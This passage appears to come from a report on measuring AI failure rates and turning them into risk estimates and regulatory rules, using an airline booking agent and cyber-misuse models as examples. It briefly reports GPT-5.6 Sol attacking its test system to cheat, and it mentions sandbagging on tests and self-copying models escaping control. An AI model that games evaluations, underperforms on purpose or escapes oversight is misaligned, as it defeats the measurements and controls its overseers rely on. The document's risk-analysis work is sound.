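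Trends in overall ability have since proved useful for short-range forecasts. After testing GPT-5, METR made a prediction limited to incremental development of similar models, which it thought was unlikely to pose certain severe risks, such as models automating AI research. METR then estimated the time horizon of a successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 162 minutes, which was in line with the trend, though the range was wide, from 75 to 350 minutes. When its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol failed, METR relied partly on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

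The airline could use such a trend to guess when agents will manage longer bookings, but not how often the next model will move money without approval. Specific failures don't necessarily follow the trend in ability. Calculator hacking, for instance, was new in GPT-5.1, so there was no earlier rate to extrapolate.

### When no probability can be defended

Some of these shifts give a regulator something to measure. The airline can count group bookings each day and check whether they have become more common than the test allowed for. It can record every change to the agent's tools, permissions and model, even if it can't predict how much a change will matter. It can also look for new kinds of failure in real use, though it can't reliably detect very rare ones. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues put the detection limit for new misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000.

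For other shifts, people have no sound basis for estimating a probability. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can calculate or measure probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. Economists now call the latter Knightian uncertainty. It is an extreme form of epistemic uncertainty, in which people may not even be able to list the possible outcomes. The 20% chance that B will fail its next task is a risk in Knight's sense, because thousands of similar tasks support that figure. The chance that someone will invent a new way to deceive B next year is much closer to Knightian uncertainty.

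Some statisticians would point out that a person can always state a probability, for instance by deciding which bets to accept, but that probability may not help a regulator. Suppose one expert puts the chance that the next update will introduce an unknown serious failure at 1 in 100, and another puts it at 1 in a million. If no record favours either figure, the result of a calculation based on one of them depends mainly on which expert the regulator asked. A record of past updates would help if future updates were of the same kind. It would be much less relevant after a change to a new type of model, or after the first use of agents that negotiate with other companies' agents.

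Kolt points out that "unknown unknowns" by definition cannot be forecast reliably, and warns that conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss whatever is hard to quantify. A kind of harm can still occur when no one can estimate its probability, and people can prepare for it without that estimate.

A failure that nobody could have quantified beforehand may become measurable once it has happened. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test in which agents struggling with very hard security exercises could cheat by attacking the surrounding test system. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI cautions that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every limit on its authority, because the test covers only two planted targets in unusually difficult exercises.

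## How does a failure rate become an estimate of risk?

A failure rate gives the number of failures per task. The harm they cause also depends on how many tasks the system handles, who uses it, which mistakes its safeguards catch and how much damage the rest do. For an airline's booking agent, the expected loss in a year is

expected loss = tasks per year × violation rate × share that safeguards miss × average loss per violation

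Two companies could use agents with the same violation rate and comply equally well with the same legal limit, yet one could cause thousands of times as much harm as the other.

### The same rate at two scales

Suppose a small airline and a global booking company use the same agent with no further safeguards, and it makes one serious unauthorised transaction per 10,000 tasks. Of every 1,000 such transactions, 999 cost $1,000 each and one costs $1 million, perhaps because the agent cancels all the flights for a large conference. The average loss per unauthorised transaction is about $2,000, and half of that comes from the single $1 million loss.

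| | Small airline | Booking company |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 10,000 | 100 million |
| Expected violations per year | 1 | 10,000 |
| Expected million-dollar losses per year | 0.001 | 10 |
| Expected total loss per year | $2,000 | $20 million |

The risk to a customer making one booking is the same at both companies. A regulator who wants to protect each customer can therefore limit the failure rate, but one who wants to limit total damage also needs to know the exposure.

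Losses are heavy-tailed when very large ones are rare but still make up much of the total, as in this example. The average of such losses is hard to estimate from experience. The small airline would wait about 1,000 years, on average, for its first million-dollar loss, so the average loss in its records will almost certainly be $1,000, half the true figure. Even among 1,000 recorded violations, there is a 37% chance of no million-dollar loss.

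Safeguards can reduce the risk without much change in the failure rate. If the booking company's staff had to approve every transaction above $10,000, and stopped all the unauthorised ones, they would prevent only about ten of the 10,000 violations, but the expected loss would fall by half, to $10 million. Users can also raise the risk. If fraudsters learned to trigger the million-dollar mistake and made it ten times as common, the number of violations would rise by only 0.9%, but the expected loss would rise to $110 million.

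### Building a risk model

The booking company can count its tasks and look up its losses. This is much harder for a general-purpose model that criminals might misuse, because the harm depends on how many of them try, what they attempt and how well their victims defend themselves. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) of SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, propose a method for estimating such harm. For misuse, the basic equation is

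annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 20 criminal groups each attack 50 small businesses a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected harm is $10 million a year. If AI raised these figures to 30 groups, 100 attacks per group, an 8% success rate and $250,000 per success, the expected harm would rise sixfold to $60 million a year, even though none of the four factors more than doubled.

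The method has six steps. Modellers first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a form of attack. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues considered categories that gave 560 possible combinations. They kept a small number by looking for attacks that were plausible, had happened often or were likely to benefit from AI.

The second step is to break each attack into stages, such as getting into a network, moving between its computers and encrypting the files. If the attacker must complete every stage, the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each stage, given success at the previous one. If either of two independent approaches, A or B, would be enough, the chance of success is P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

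Third, the modellers estimate each factor as it would be without AI, using past incidents and other statistics. A specialist then reviews the estimates. To test this review, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer objected to all three, which is encouraging, although the test involved only one reviewer and one model.

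The fourth and fifth steps bring in AI. The modellers choose a test of AI ability for each factor and ask experts what a given result would mean in practice. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malicious software if the hardest exercise its AI could solve was exercise X. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons as a group and then answer again. This is a form of expert elicitation, a structured way to turn specialists' judgements into probabilities.

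Finally, a Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates by repeated random sampling. Each repetition picks an expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and multiplies the values to get one possible figure for annual harm. Many repetitions give a distribution, which could support a statement such as "there is a 10% chance that expected annual harm exceeds $50 million". Drawing every value from the same expert keeps that expert's views together, such as pessimism about both the chance of success and the damage.

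Breaking an attack into stages gives experts narrower questions and shows where a safeguard would help most. But it can leave out ways the attack could succeed that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall estimate, and two experts may imagine different attacks when they estimate the same stage. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts instead directly estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over five years, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. This method suits a wide survey of risks, but a critic who disagrees with an answer has no separate stages to examine.

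### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine scenarios, ranging from fraudulent emails sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It measures AI ability with Cybench, which has 40 hacking exercises, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software flaws. It compares a world without useful AI with two others. In one, attackers have the best AI available in October 2025, which could solve 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. In the other, AI can solve every exercise.

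In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated harm was higher with the best AI of 2025 than without AI. Fraudulent email showed the largest proportional increase. Estimated harm rose significantly again when AI could solve every exercise. None of the four factors in the equation was consistently the main cause of the increases.

Human experts supplied the AI estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal files and demand payment. The researchers approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability, and then repeat them after the discussion. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds.

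Human experts and the language model both estimated the ransomware scenario, so it shows how much this substitution matters. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. After the simulation multiplied the estimates together, the increase in harm could be more than ten times as large with the human estimates as with the model's. If the same pattern holds for the other eight scenarios, their results are too low.

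The human estimates also had a wide, lopsided range. A few very large simulated values pulled the mean above the interquartile range, which contains the middle half of the values. Experts whose best guesses were far from everyone else's had a reason to give wider ranges, but they did not always do so. The correlation between a guess's distance from the others and the width of its range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38. One expert's figure for a world with AI was a third of their figure for a world without it, apparently because they overlooked the starting value.

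In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the best AI of 2025 seemed to reduce harm. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. Suppose that without AI, there is a 95% chance that the average attack costs $1 million and a 5% chance that it costs $41 million, for a mean of $3 million. If an estimator then puts the cost with AI between $1.1 million and $1.3 million, the mean falls by 60%, to about $1.2 million, because the estimator left out the small chance of a very large loss. Yet the most likely cost has risen by 20%. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

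### Bayesian networks

Multiplying a chain of factors can be misleading when one cause affects several of them. A Bayesian network deals with this by showing how the variables depend on each other in a diagram. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. SaferAI's models are Bayesian networks, and Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommend using them in their January 2026 study of cyber thresholds.

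Jackson and colleagues apply the idea to phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into revealing passwords or other information. They consider how AI makes messages more realistic, helps attackers choose and study targets, automates the technical work and increases the number of attacks. They also consider defences.

A much smaller network, with invented numbers, shows how the calculation works. Suppose there is a 60% chance that an attacker's AI can tailor messages well to each recipient. That ability affects both whether a message gets past the spam filter and whether the recipient believes it.

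| Type of message | Gets past the filter | Tricks a recipient who sees it | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well tailored | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| Generic | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |

The chance that a message succeeds is 0.6 × 3% + 0.4 × 0.2%, or about 1.9%. Multiplying the average chance of passing the filter, 22%, by the average chance of tricking a recipient, 6.8%, gives only 1.5% because it ignores the shared cause.

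The network can also take in new evidence. Suppose testers have an exercise that an AI with this ability passes 90% of the time and one without it passes 15% of the time. If the attacker's AI passes, the chance that it has the ability rises to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15) = 0.9

and the chance that a message succeeds rises to about 2.7%.

Some of these numbers could come from data. A company could send its staff harmless imitations of phishing messages to measure how well its filter works and how staff respond. Jackson and colleagues want to base the network's probabilities on standard tests, attempts by specialists to misuse a model, and other evaluations. But the starting figure of 60% and the choice of which arrows to draw are judgements.

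SaferAI's models similarly combine data with judgement. The figures for a world without AI come largely from police, security companies and past incidents, though these data are uneven because attackers seldom publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet. The estimates of AI's effect rest on judgement, because no data directly connect a score on Cybench or BountyBench with success in real attacks.

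Some other fields depend even more on expert judgement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) notes that cybersecurity experts can use decades of recorded breaches, while experts on biological attacks must mostly reason about events that have never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports concerns that few specialists understand both AI development and the field where the harm would occur, and that consulting them takes a lot of time and money. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also relies on expert elicitation. It suggests that risk models could depend less on elicitation if they drew more directly on tests of AI models and on uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

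### How uncertainty multiplies

Uncertainty in each factor carries through to the total. Suppose the estimate of $10 million a year for ransomware is a middle estimate, and each of its four factors could be three times too high or three times too low. If all four were three times too low, the true figure would be 3⁴, or 81, times the estimate. But if the errors are independent, some will probably offset others. On a logarithmic scale, independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so four equal errors are together twice as large as one:

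√(4 × (log 3)²) = 2 × log 3 = log 9

The product is therefore uncertain by a factor of about nine in either direction, from about $1.1 million to $90 million. This assumes that each range covers the same share of a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, such as 95%. The expected harm is about $19 million, higher than the $10 million estimate, because an estimate nine times too low is off by far more dollars than one nine times too high.

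Shared causes usually widen the range. If every pair of errors has the same correlation, the results are as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Uncertainty either way | Range for the ransomware estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Factor of 9 | $1.1 million to $90 million |
| 0.5 | Factor of 32 | $310,000 to $320 million |
| 1 | Factor of 81 | $120,000 to $810 million |

If attacks become more likely to succeed, more criminals will probably attempt them, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their risk models don't include this link. If testers fail to bring out an AI model's full ability, or the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate that depends on its test scores will probably be too low, which could affect every scenario at once. Murray and colleagues expect that, in a more complete network, the chance that tests understate a model's ability would influence the results more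 than anything else.

Heavy-tailed losses also make the average loss harder to estimate, because people find it hard to allow for rare disasters. An expert who had mostly seen the booking company's $1,000 losses might put the average between $800 and $1,500, when it is really $2,000. The experts' ranges also describe their uncertainty about the average, not how much individual losses vary. Both SaferAI papers recommend modelling extreme losses separately, which could help estimate the chance that losses exceed a given amount. Some decision-makers may find that more useful than an average.

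A factor that someone can count adds no uncertainty. If the ransomware model's four factors were equally uncertain, measuring one of them exactly would reduce the overall uncertainty from a factor of nine to about 6.7. The booking company knows how many tasks its agent handles, so that factor adds no uncertainty to its estimate. Public records of AI incidents usually lack that number.

### Incidents without a denominator

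Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI, and the monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development lists thousands. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) explains why these counts are a poor measure of risk. If reported incidents double in a year, AI systems may be failing more often, or people may be using them twice as much, noticing more failures or reporting more of those they notice. A regulator can't tell which without knowing the exposure, meaning how much the systems are used.

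Self-driving cars are an exception because companies and regulators can count both crashes and miles, so researchers can compare Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings, nobody agrees on the denominator. It could be the number of fakes made, the number of people who see them or the number of situations in which they could do harm.

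Hiring software is so widely used that the lack of data on its role in decisions can be easy to miss. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of the 500 largest US companies use software to track job applicants. But employers don't have to disclose when AI influences a decision, and vendors don't report how many decisions their software affects.

Medicine has better records but several possible denominators. Suppose ten patients at a hospital suffer harm after AI contributed to their care.

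| What the hospital counts | Number in a year | Harm per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every output from an AI system | 1,000,000 | 0.1 |
| Decisions in which a clinician responded to AI advice | 50,000 | 2 |
| Patient visits in which an AI system was active | 20,000 | 5 |

Under a limit of 1 in 10,000, the hospital would comply on the first measure but not on the other two. The second measure seems the most useful for judging AI advice because it counts the occasions when AI could have affected a decision. Santoro thinks hospitals could collect it if their records consistently marked such decisions. The rate still would not show that AI caused the harm, since some patients would have suffered it anyway. Establishing the cause would require a comparison with similar patients whose doctors didn't use AI.

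Santoro also wants hospitals to report rates separately by race, gender, type of insurance and kind of care. An overall rate of 2 in 10,000 could hide a rate of 1 in 10,000 for nine-tenths of patients and 11 in 10,000 for the rest. A regulator of booking agents could avoid much of the problem by requiring companies to define a task the same way and to report the number of tasks along with the number of incidents.

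### Are the numbers worth having?

Critics worry that risk models make guesses look like measurements. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare different kinds of risk. A ransomware estimate of "$10 million" sounds much more certain than "between $1 million and $90 million", and officials may remember only the $10 million. Some harms, such as discrimination and human rights violations, are also hard to express as a number.

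A simulation also leaves out any scenario not built into it. Nine kinds of cyberattack are a small part of all cybercrime, so their sum is not the total risk. The method works especially poorly for new kinds of attack, because it multiplies the number of past attempts, which is zero, so the estimate is zero too. Other simplifications make the estimates too high. Murray and colleagues assumed that attackers could get around a model's safeguards, and did not consider in detail how defenders might use AI. These errors may partly cancel out, but nobody knows by how much.

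Consulting more experts helps less if they rely on the same reports or share the same assumptions. By the formula for related test tasks, nine experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much information as 1.8 independent ones. Five characters played by one language model are probably even less independent. The model's estimates varied less than the human experts' did, but Murray and colleagues acknowledge that this could reflect a lack of diversity rather than real agreement.

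The modellers reply that people who avoid numbers still make assumptions, but those assumptions are harder to check. If one official calls the risk from an AI system "moderate" and another calls it "serious", they may not know why they disagree. With a risk model, they might find that they disagree only about how many criminals would use AI, and look for evidence on that. Also, if a risk model forecasts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage doesn't change, someone must revise the model, whereas a forecast that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to disprove.

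This reply is persuasive only if somebody checks. So far, Murray and colleagues have mainly compared one set of estimates with another, and they recognise that both could be wrong. They hope to publish predictions before uplift studies and then compare them with the results. Real crime figures would be a more direct test, but AI models and attackers' methods change at the same time, so it is hard to know what caused any rise.

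Risk models are easier to defend when they compare options, because uncertainty that affects both options equally cancels out. Suppose the booking company doesn't know whether its agent makes 5,000 or 20,000 unauthorised transactions a year. Its estimate of the total loss could range from $10 million to $40 million, but having staff approve transactions above $10,000 would halve the loss in either case. The company would still need to know what share of its losses comes from those large transactions, which it would learn more about by studying its largest past losses than by running more ordinary test tasks.

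## How should a regulator decide when the evidence is uncertain?

Suppose the airline's agent makes one serious unauthorised transaction in 20,000 test tasks. Its observed rate is 0.5 per 10,000, half the legal limit. But the 95% lower bound on its true rate is about 0.03 per 10,000 and the 95% upper bound is about 2.4, so the agent could be much safer than the law requires, or its rate could be more than double the limit.

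When the limit lies between the lower and upper bounds, the burden of proof decides the case. A developer who has to prove that the agent is safe will fail because the upper bound is above the limit, and a regulator who has to prove that it is dangerous will fail because the lower bound is below the limit.

### Who should have to prove it?

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that AI developers should bear the burden of proof because they should fully understand the threat from their products before selling them. It borrows this reasoning from Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who observed in a 1995 dissent about French nuclear tests that the party causing a threat may hold most of the information about it. The developer of the airline's agent likewise has the logs and can run another 10,000 tasks, while the regulator sees only what the developer sends.

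The burden of proof also affects how much testing developers do. If the regulator had to prove danger, a developer could protect itself by testing very little. Two violations in 5,000 tasks would be four times the limit, but the lower bound on the violation rate would still be within it. Requiring the developer to prove safety removes that incentive, because a short test then hurts only the developer.

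The main argument against this burden is that refusing an agent can also harm customers. If the airline's staff make three such mistakes per 10,000 tasks, customers may be worse off without an agent whose error rate is, at best estimate, 0.5 per 10,000. A regulator could therefore ask only that an agent be no worse than whatever it replaces. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against using existing AI models as the comparison, because accepted risk could then grow with every release. If each update were allowed to be 10% more dangerous than the last, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as dangerous as the original. A fixed comparison, such as the staff's error rate before the airline used any agent, avoids this.

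### What each rule gets wrong

A regulator can compare the limit with the observed rate, with either confidence bound, or with the observed rate plus a safety margin. The table shows how often each rule misclassifies a safe agent, whose true rate is half the limit, and a dangerous agent, whose true rate is twice the limit.

| Approve the agent if | Blocks the safe agent (20,000 tasks) | Permits the dangerous agent (20,000 tasks) | Blocks the safe agent (100,000 tasks) | Permits the dangerous agent (100,000 tasks) |
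|---|---|---|---|---|
| The upper bound is within the limit | 100% | 0% | 56% | under 0.01% |
| The observed rate is at most half the limit | 26% | 9% | 38% | under 0.01% |
| The observed rate is within the limit | 8% | 24% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| The lower bound is within the limit | 0.1% | 79% | under 0.01% | 16% |

No agent can pass the upper-bound rule on a 20,000-task test, because even with no failures the upper bound is 1.5 per 10,000, which is above the limit. On a 100,000-task test, the rule stops nearly every dangerous agent but also blocks more than half of the safe ones. Comparing the observed failure rate with the limit works surprisingly well on the longer test. On the shorter test, it permits about a quarter of the dangerous agents, and a company could choose an even shorter test.

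With a margin of one half, the safe agent's true rate is exactly at the cut-off, so more testing doesn't help it, though it would help an agent with a lower rate.

If a report leaves out the interval, a regulator may not be able to tell whether a system passes the upper-bound rule. In one example, Lee and colleagues judge a system acceptable because its risk score of 0.18 is below the organisation's limit of 0.25. If the score were a failure rate, it could come from 9 failures in 50 tests, with an upper bound of 0.29, or from 180 failures in 1,000 tests, with an upper bound of 0.20. Under the upper-bound rule, the regulator would refuse the system after the short test and approve it after the long one, although the score is the same. Lee and colleagues recommend confidence bounds for this kind of argument elsewhere in the same paper.

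Lee and colleagues also describe a trial in which an AI model replaced one of two human reviewers of bids for government contracts. The AI and a human reviewer were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans, which they call slightly better. The trial used 200 invented cases, so the difference is less than half a case. If each figure came from 200 separate yes-or-no results, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 percentage points in the AI's favour to nearly 3 points against it. The result therefore supports the claim that using the AI is not much worse than using a second human, but not the claim that it is better.

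### Weighing one mistake against the other

None of the rules in the table considers how bad each mistake would be. An expected-loss rule does, by refusing an agent if

P(over the limit) × cost of wrongly permitting > P(within the limit) × cost of wrongly blocking

If the regulator starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, one violation in 20,000 tasks leaves a 41% probability that the agent is over the limit. The regulator should then refuse the agent if wrongly approving it would be more than about 1.5 times as bad as wrongly refusing it. By the same formula, a regulator who requires a 95% probability of compliance is treating a wrong approval as 19 times as bad as a wrong refusal. That might be reasonable for an aircraft's controls but is harder to justify for refunds the airline can reverse.

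The 41% depends on the starting assumption, so a developer and a regulator could get different answers from the same test. The costs are also open to argument, partly because different people bear them. With the same starting assumption, the agent's average estimated rate is 1 in 10,000, because the small chance of a much higher rate raises the average above the observed 0.5 in 10,000. At $2,000 per violation, the expected harm is 20 cents per task. If the agent saves the airline 50 cents per task, the savings exceed the expected harm, but the airline's customers bear that harm.

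Some regulators are deliberately stricter about very large harms than expected loss would require. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule under which an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely, although ten times less likely would be enough to keep the expected loss the same. They suggest a larger safety margin when the harm would be more serious or harder to undo.

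A margin can also cover errors that a confidence interval leaves out. Suppose the regulator suspects that the testers missed half of the violations and that real customers will cause twice as many as the test customers did. The upper bound from the test would then have to be no more than a quarter of the limit, which would take about 120,000 tasks without a failure. This protects customers if the suspicions are right, but it requires four times as many test tasks, which would be unnecessary if they are wrong. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers of the most advanced models often leave safety margins out of their frameworks.

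### Asking for more evidence

A regulator can postpone the choice between approval and refusal. When a confidence interval overlaps the limit, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends collecting a larger sample. The interval for the agent with one violation in 20,000 tasks overlaps the limit in this way. The regulator needs to fix the stopping rule in advance.

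The statistician Abraham Wald developed such a rule in the 1940s. It compares how well the results fit two possible failure rates, and testing stops when the results fit one rate 19 times better than the other. With rates of 1 in 10,000 (the limit) and 1 in 100,000 (a tenth of the limit), the rule works as follows.

| Violations so far | Refuse if this many occur within | Approve after |
|---|---|---|
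| 0 | – | 32,700 tasks |
| 1 | – | 58,300 tasks |
| 2 | 18,500 tasks | 83,900 tasks |
| 3 | 44,000 tasks | 109,500 tasks |

The airline's agent would need another 38,300 tasks without a violation to be approved. Two more violations before the 44,000th task would lead to refusal. The rule approves an agent exactly at the limit at most about 5% of the time, and refuses an agent at a tenth of the limit no more often than that. Its main drawback is how it treats agents in between. An agent at half the limit is legal, but the rule would refuse it more often than not, because its results usually fit the limit better than a tenth of the limit.

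Evidence can also let a regulator be cautious while giving up less of AI's benefits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models rules for pacing AI development, where a regulator wants to promise both a ceiling on risk and a deadline but doesn't know how productive safety research will be. If the regulator cannot rule out productivity of half the best estimate, no rule can guarantee both. If it can rule out anything below 69% of the best estimate, guaranteeing both means giving up 13% of the services that AI would provide over five years. If it can rule out anything below the best estimate, the loss falls to 4.1%. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but they show why a regulator might pay for research before setting a rule.

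### When no probability is defensible

More test tasks don't help much with Knightian uncertainty, where people have no sound basis for a probability. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* quotes a reading of the precautionary principle that would justify regulating an uncertain risk until someone disproves it. Taken literally, this rule could block almost anything, because nobody can prove that an agent has no unknown failures. It would also be impossible to calculate how many safe systems the rule had blocked.

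A narrower precaution is to restrict only some uses of a model, so that it could still help with less sensitive work. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that regulators could forbid certain uses of AI models when risk estimates are highly uncertain, even if the estimated risk is not yet critical. It mentions healthcare and lending as areas that call for caution.

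A regulator can also limit the possible damage without estimating its probability. If the airline's payment system caps the agent at $50 per refund and 1,000 refunds a day, the agent can pay out at most $50,000 a day even if every refund is wrong. The cap has to be outside the agent's control, and it works only for harms that have a natural maximum. A refund cap would not stop the agent from revealing a customer's address.

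### Should a numerical limit decide?

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, make a strong case that a public authority should set a limit on the acceptable probability of failure and define the range of conditions it covers. A statistical test then produces an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if that bound is within the limit. Their best argument is that if the authority doesn't decide how much failure to accept, the developer does so privately when it decides that its product is good enough. They compare the limit to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for getting around. A published limit also lets anyone repeat the test and challenge the result.

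The proposed test is less convincing than the argument for a public limit. It measures how often small random changes to inputs that a system handles correctly cause an error, so it leaves out inputs that the system already gets wrong. It also assumes that certain scores follow a bell curve, but with language models and typing errors they often don't. In one check, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but an error that size would be 17 times the airline's limit.

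The required sample size is an even bigger problem. Levy and Perl describe certifying an automatic braking system to one failure in a billion hours with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can be from the true one. For a margin of error t and a chance α of being wrong, it requires

n = ln(1/α) / (2t²)

samples. With t at one in a billion and α at 1%, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. At a million samples per second, that would take 73,000 years. The airline's limit is much less strict, and the zero-failure test needs only about 30,000 tasks, so a numerical rule is more practical there.

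Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform but not determine decisions about advanced models, because they think a strict rule is only as good as the risk estimate behind it. A company that exceeded a threshold might instead have to notify its board or regulator, who could have a veto, or pay for deeper tests by outsiders. A company could also keep a capability threshold that its risk estimates suggested was too lenient, if it had good reason to distrust those estimates.

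With this flexibility, a company will probably find more reasons to distrust an unwelcome estimate than a welcome one. Koessler and colleagues themselves want companies to set thresholds in advance so that they can't decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. The same reasoning suggests that companies should specify in advance what would justify overriding an estimate, and that someone outside the company should decide whether to override it. Their caution about estimates is less relevant to the airline, which can count unauthorised transactions directly.

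Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, doubts that numbers should have the central role and argues for a qualitative approach, in which people affected by AI help to judge its risks through social and political discussion. He thinks numbers give a false sense of certainty, because AI changes quickly and a system that works well for one population may harm another. The choice to quantify also determines which harms count. If the airline's agent never made an unauthorised payment, it would meet the legal limit even if it often refused valid refunds to customers who write poor English. Scoring 30,000 tasks only for unauthorised payments would miss these refusals, which a meeting with customers might reveal.

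However, a company can't easily tell in advance whether it will satisfy a qualitative judgement, and the public can't easily tell whether two companies were treated the same. Budish accepts some unpredictability as a consequence of his approach. His position is closer to Levy and Perl's than it first appears, because all three want the limit to come from public deliberation. Customers could help choose which harms to measure and how much to tolerate, and testers could then check whether an agent complied.

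Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, argues that risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody could have known about beforehand, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She prefers rules for specific uses, ways to redress harm after it occurs, and insurance. This approach suits a $2,000 unauthorised payment, which the airline can refund, but is much less suited to deaths or to losses too large for a company or its insurer to pay. Insurers would also face part of the measurement problem, because they have to estimate how often losses will occur when they set premiums.

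### Should unpredictable systems face stricter limits?

A rule based on the upper bound is already stricter on poorly understood systems, so a regulator need not also set a lower limit for unpredictable ones. Suppose one agent has one violation in 20,000 tasks and another has ten in 200,000. Both have an observed rate of 0.5 per 10,000, but their upper bounds are 2.4 and 0.85, so only the agent with the longer record passes. Halving the limit for the agent with the shorter record would penalise the same lack of evidence twice.

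A regulator also does not need to set a lower limit when individual failures are hard to foresee, provided that the limit applies to the agent and its safeguards together. Suppose two agents each attempt four unauthorised transactions per 10,000 tasks. One attempts them only on group bookings, and the airline's screening program sends 90% of those bookings to staff. This reduces the agent's rate to 0.4 per 10,000, which is within the limit. The other agent's attempts follow no pattern, so the program cannot screen for them and the rate stays at 4.

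The case for using unpredictability to trigger extra duties is better. A measured failure rate covers only the failures people counted. If an agent's behaviour is hard to explain, people have less reason to expect its next failure to resemble its last. The regulator could require the airline to log every action, delay large payments so staff can reverse them, and retest the agent more often. These duties would reduce the damage from a new kind of failure, whereas a lower limit on unauthorised transactions might not.

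If a regulator applies one limit on the violation rate to the whole system, including its reviewers, the requirements on the agent become stricter as its autonomy increases. When reviewers miss a share m of the violations, the agent's own rate can be as high as the limit divided by m, and m rises as the agent's work gets less review.

| What the agent may do | Share of violations that staff stop | Highest acceptable rate for the agent alone |
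|---|---|---|
| Draft refunds for staff to approve | 90% | 10 per 10,000 |
| Issue refunds that staff can cancel for an hour | 50% | 2 per 10,000 |
| Issue refunds alone | 0% | 1 per 10,000 |

The percentages are invented, and a regulator would have to measure them, for example by hiding known violations among the drafts. Levy and Perl cite research showing that people who oversee fast automated systems tend to trust them too much. If reviewers caught 70% of violations instead of 90%, an agent with a rate of 10 would cause three violations per 10,000, three times the limit. An agent that acts alone can also repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices, which may justify a further margin.

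For more dangerous kinds of autonomy, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends setting the threshold well before the point society most wants to avoid. If that point is a model that can copy itself, the threshold should be several levels of ability lower. A regulator can tighten the rules for a booking agent after a bad month, but it may not be able to correct its mistake once a model has spread beyond its developer's control.

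### Meeting the limit without being safe

Any firm limit gives companies a reason to report low figures. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk estimates are especially easy to manipulate, because they depend on judgement and a company can make the result it wants look plausible. They suggest involving more assessors, including outsiders, and dividing a risk into parts. For a biological attack, separate assessors could estimate how much AI helps with the idea, the materials, the production, the formulation and the release. Each assessor would then find it harder to steer the total, although the company could still choose assessors who tend to give low estimates.

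Test results leave less room for judgement, but companies can manipulate them too. An agent whose violation rate is exactly at the legal limit has a 5% chance of completing 29,960 tasks without a violation. If its developer ran that test ten times and submitted the best result, the chance of at least one clean result would be 40%. The regulator can prevent this by requiring developers to register each test before it starts and report every result. It also needs to define what counts as one task, since a company that counted one refund request as five tasks would cut its violation rate to a fifth.

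Companies can also divide a risk into categories until each looks small. If an agent could move money wrongly in 20 ways and the full limit applied to each way separately, the total risk could be 20 times the limit. Koessler and colleagues give the example of US rocket launches, where regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of explosive debris, toxic gas and blast pressure. The regulators replaced these limits with a combined limit of 100 in a million, so a launch company could gain nothing by moving risk from one category to another.

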